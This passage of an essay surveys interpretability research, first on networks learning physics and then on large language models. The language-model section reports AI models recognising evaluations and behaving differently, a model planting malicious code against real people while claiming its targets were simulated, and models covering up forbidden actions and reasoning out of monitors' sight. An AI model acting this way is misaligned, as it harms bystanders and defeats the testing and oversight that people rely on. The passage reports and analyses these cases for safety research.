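where t is the time step and ω measures how fast the mass oscillates. For a given spring and time step, the terms that multiply x and v are four fixed numbers. With ω = 1 and a step of a quarter of a cycle, the formulas reduce to x′ = v and v′ = −x, so a mass released from rest at 1 arrives at 0 with velocity −1.

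The researchers compared this method, called the matrix exponential, with two approximate methods that people use for such problems. The four numbers were easier to find in the networks than the corresponding quantities for the other methods, and they explained up to 78% of the variation in part of a network's internal state. When the researchers replaced that part with one reconstructed from the four numbers alone, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing.

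The intervention shows that these networks could use the four numbers, although beating a guess is a weak test. The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, where the numbers explained at most 16% of the variation. The researchers also chose the three candidates from a textbook list, and they don't rule out that the networks combine the matrix exponential with something else.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, obtained a more favorable result by examining only what networks produce. They trained six video generators on clips of hanging lamps shaken by earthquakes, with a loss that measured only the match to the clips. A real pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

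period ≈ T × (1 + θ²/16)

where T is the period of a very small swing and θ is the largest angle in radians. The period is about 7% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. Five of the six generators reproduced this when the lamp swung freely, although the effects that cause it made up only 0.74% of the lamp's squared motion in the training clips.

All five managed it after seeing two seconds of a correct swing. When given only one picture of a lamp held at an angle, four failed and the fifth succeeded in three runs out of four. The generator with the second-lowest error on the earthquake clips showed the lamp hanging motionless in the air. So a network that reproduces a law under some conditions can violate it under others.

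Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases. This definition is reasonable if the goal is realistic video, but it is less demanding than the test with forces, because the orbit transformer also predicted the motion of new planets correctly.

Networks can also get a motion roughly right while breaking a law the motion should obey. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports simulated motions whose energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as that of the true motions. The ratio makes the error seem larger than it is, because the true energy hardly varies.

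### Physics equations and fluids

Each of these experiments concerns one or two systems. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained networks for tables, including two versions of TabPFN, on data generated from 316 physics equations. The best of these networks generally outperformed six conventional methods, even after the researchers tuned those methods.

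The results were worse outside the range of the data. The networks received 200 exact measurements of a slowly decaying oscillation, covering times from 0 to 2, and had to predict its course up to time 6. All four fitted the oscillation where they had data, but beyond it their predictions flattened out within about half a cycle, near the correct resting point. Someone who recognized the equation could have continued the curve exactly.

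They also checked whether the networks use physical units. For example, the period of a pendulum making small swings can depend on its length L and on gravity g only through √(L/g), because no other combination of the two is a time. This reduces a problem with two inputs to finding one constant. If the networks used units this way, their errors should depend on how many inputs remain after such a reduction, but the errors depended mainly on the number of columns in the table.

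That test is hard for the networks because they receive numbers without units. None of the four had been trained on tables generated by physical laws either, so the results are better evidence about their training data than about what such networks could learn. The results do show that a network can be the best available predictor on hundreds of physics problems without having learned any physics.

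Fluids are a harder case because the flow has many interacting parts and physicists describe it in several ways. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined Walrus, a network that simulates fluids and other continuous materials. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks Walrus's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It produced more than 20,000 features, so they decided which to examine first using a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls.

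The researchers concentrated on shear flow, in which neighboring layers of fluid move at different speeds. Some features played similar roles in several versions of the flow, but only intermittently, and they didn't correspond neatly to the parts into which physicists usually divide a flow. Walrus also made systematic errors, such as making structures too spread out or too concentrated, and the researchers linked some of these to changes in particular features.

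The mismatch might mean that Walrus predicts fluids in an unfamiliar way, or it might come from the autoencoder or from the choice to study a single layer. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald leave this open. Physicists can at least compare the features with simulations and a well-tested theory of fluids, which they would not have for a subject whose laws nobody knows.

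## Large language models, where no interpretable rival exists

Large language models are good at holding a conversation, writing a program and summarizing a contract. Nobody knows any laws for these tasks or has an interpretable model that does them well.

The most readable language model is a table of how often each word follows the few words before it. Anyone can understand a single entry, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs of preceding words and 125 trillion triples. Even a table of triples can't link a question to a fact mentioned a page earlier. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well would therefore not affect large language models. Anyone who wants their capabilities has to rely on tests, inspect the trained network, build networks that are easier to inspect, or wait until one of these methods works better.

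### The argument for releasing a tested model

Developers mainly rely on tests. Their argument for releasing a new model runs roughly as follows.

1. Capability tests show what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.
2. Behavior tests show how often it does things its developer doesn't want, such as deceiving a user or getting around a restriction.
3. The model behaves in use as it did in the tests.
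4. Given the safeguards around the model, the remaining risk is acceptable.

So the developer may release it.

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing the model is a reason to expect test results to hold in use, because users get exactly the weights that evaluators tested. If the model kept learning from its users, its weights would change after testing and this reason would no longer apply.

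Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is again a value judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) discusses how Anthropic made this judgment for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In one biology exercise, graders scored none of the experts' reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But they estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have changed the decision.

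Outsiders have limited means of checking such decisions. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) explains that the reviewers had only the report to work from and that Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from the pace of development and the cost of computing.

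### Tests that the model recognizes

Volkswagen once sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Road measurements exposed the excess, which more official tests would have missed.

A language model can come to depend on similar clues without anyone programming it to. Its weights stay the same between testing and use, but its inputs differ. A test scenario may contain a suspiciously convenient password or a company that doesn't exist, and the model's training data include plenty of writing about how people test AI. If its behavior depends on such clues, good behavior in tests may not carry over to use. The developer creates this distribution shift by running a recognizable test.

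In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, also gives this figure.

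Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehavior. If the tests are a random sample of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehavior is below 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce a clean record only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Now suppose that in 960 of these runs the model considered that it might be in a test. Only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this, and 40 clean runs can rule out only rates above about 7%. Those 40 may also have offered unusually little opportunity to misbehave.

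The 96% doesn't show that suspecting a test changed the model's behavior. The model may have considered that it was being tested and dismissed the idea, or it may have behaved the same either way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the second case evaluation invariance. Test results from an invariant model would be informative even if it recognized every test.

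Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal state during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to count, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model behave.

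Suspecting a test could make a model behave better or worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by planting malicious code in software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. So a model that suspects a test may behave worse, and it may also have that suspicion in real use.

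Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. This is sensible, but good behavior under the same suspicion is much less reassuring. Newer Claude models did better in the investigations that followed the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

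Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Both findings give developers a reason to examine the network itself.

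### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. Its practitioners can read every number in the network, but most single units respond to a jumble of unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Two units, for example, can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction:

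A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A value of −0.5 in the first unit could mean B or C, so that unit doesn't stand for any one concept. To look for A, we can multiply each unit's value by A's number for that unit and add the results. This gives 1 if A is present and −0.5 if B or C is. If we then replace negative results with zero, only A gives a nonzero result, provided only one concept is present at a time.

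Nobody knows the directions in a real network in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the method that the fluid researchers used on Walrus, learns them by approximating each internal state x as a sum of a few directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions and the amounts f, none of them negative, to minimize

squared error of the approximation + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalizes using many directions at once, so most of the amounts are zero for any given text. Researchers call the directions features and name each one by looking at the texts that activate it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

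A circuit is a group of features that work together. When a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activates "Austin". The feature names are only guesses, so researchers check them by changing the features' activity. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a saliency map, because it tests a prediction of how the network will behave under changed conditions.

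### Why a model gave wrong answers

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used this approach to explain one failure. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it got them all right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a language model that copy information from earlier in the text. A head computes a list of numbers called a query at the current position and another called a key at each earlier position. It scores each earlier position by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding the results, and copies from each position in proportion to e^score. If the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores 0, the head takes 88% of its information from the correct answer. Lowering the correct answer's score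 by 3 reduces that share to 27%.

Goel, Gurnee and their co-authors found this kind of shift in Claude. Features for detecting harm affected the keys, a feature associated with refusal affected the query, and together they reduced attention to the correct answer. When the researchers suppressed the refusal feature alone, the model answered about 120 of the 129 questions correctly (93%), up from 62.

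If the model had always strategically chosen wrong answers, it would have scored close to zero. It scored 48.1%, about what guessing would achieve. This is consistent with its attention heads no longer tracking the correct answer, although the score alone can't rule out other explanations.

The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. It covers one behavior of one older model, which still answered about nine questions wrong after the intervention. They also knew in advance which behavior they wanted to explain and built the questions to trigger it, which a developer worried about an unknown behavior can't do.

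Another method translates internal states into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and a second copy to reconstruct the state from the description. When they used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model took a situation to be a test but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a fluent description can be wrong. The researchers therefore checked these findings with other methods.

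Researchers can also use inspection to estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior, which is the kind of estimate cheema wanted for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's researchers found internal directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognizing a test and suppressed them while the tests ran. Misbehavior became somewhat more common, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look better than it was. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described this work as a major influence.

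### A full account or useful tools

People who inspect networks disagree about how much they should try to understand. Amodei argued in April 2025 for an ambitious goal, a kind of brain scan that would detect most of a model's problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. His main reason is that behavioral tests are poor evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would also try to pass them, and he compares relying on such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists.

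Amodei described a race between interpretability and model capability. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability in testing, and the US to restrict chip exports to China. Democracies could then use part of a one- or two-year lead to understand their models better before building more powerful ones. This is a form of waiting, and it works only if democracies have such a lead and choose to use it this way.

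His evidence included an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. So the tools can help find a problem, but a brain scan would also have to show that a model has no serious problems. If Anthropic had found 30 million of a billion features, 97% of the features would be missing from its list, and any of those might matter.

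Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued the opposite in their May 2025 essay *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. They argue that a decade of effort has produced few useful results, and that this is to be expected of complex systems. Meteorologists don't forecast storms by tracking individual molecules, and a model that takes up terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down approach that starts with patterns of activity across many units that correspond to something like honesty, and studies how to detect and control them.

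The size of large language models is a strong argument against a full account of them but a weak one against partial accounts. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, about as much as two million books. If a few books could describe everything such a model does, people could in principle build it from the description, but decades of attempts to write down the rules of language and common sense fell far short of that. Goel, Gurnee and their co-authors, however, found a feature that explained most of Claude's wrong answers without having to compress the whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also want people to look inside models, so they disagree with Amodei mainly about which level to look at.

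The main research teams have since narrowed their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress on them. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly pursued a full understanding of networks' mechanisms, but now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

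Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Developers therefore can't count on having a full account when they decide whether to release the next model, though these reasons don't imply that such an account is impossible.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single units of open models to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Anyone who only wants a good detector may therefore not need to understand the network.

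Shone and Dunlap's other result gives a better reason to look inside a model. Some developers try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, then check that it is gone by asking the model about it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the questions alone would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

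Simon and colleagues hope that their theory of training will eventually support the work of inspecting networks, as physics supports biology. For now, people who inspect networks have to study whatever training produces, unless they change the training.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models on Python code and, after each step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

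This allows a direct test of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in language models. DARPA's chart had no units on either axis. Here, capability is measured by the model's loss when predicting code, and interpretability by the size of the circuits it uses for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, the researchers removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They removed a unit by freezing it at its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the text. The circuit's size is the number of connections that remained.

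The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model of about the same capability. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. But making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

Much of the disadvantage of sparse models is therefore extra computation rather than lower capability. Gao and colleagues report that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same capability. If a dense model cost 100 million dollars to train, its sparse equivalent would cost 10 to 100 billion. The researchers expect that sparse models will probably never be as capable as the best dense ones. They have also had trouble keeping the circuits readable in models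 with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer computes two signals: one marks any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The model could still do each task when the researchers froze everything outside that task's circuit, but it did much worse when they froze only the circuit.

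A circuit for closing lists shows what explaining a model's mechanism adds to a test score. The model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. To choose, it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 symbols, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a simple list has 0.1, so the model gets both right. But after 40 symbols, the nested list's average is only 0.05, and the model wrongly closes it with one bracket.

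Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Dense models of similar capability failed on long lists too. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Understanding the circuit made it possible to predict which new cases would go wrong, while a test made up of short lists would not have revealed the problem.

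These tasks are simple, and the researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because the circuits looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. The circuit for lists already involves units with about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt they could have traced it without examples of the task. They also accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

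*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It reports that a large fraction of the weights in sparse models can be explained, unlike those in dense models. This fraction includes the zeros, which need no explanation and make up 99.9% of the weights in the sparsest models. It also reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained, which is more informative.

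To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

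The sparse network imitates the original model, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies to it. But changing the original model's behavior in the predicted direction is stronger evidence than matching its outputs. Covering everything a leading model does would take too much computation, so Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged networks only for important behaviors, such as deception. Developers would then need examples of deception to train on, including some from situations that the model doesn't recognize as tests.
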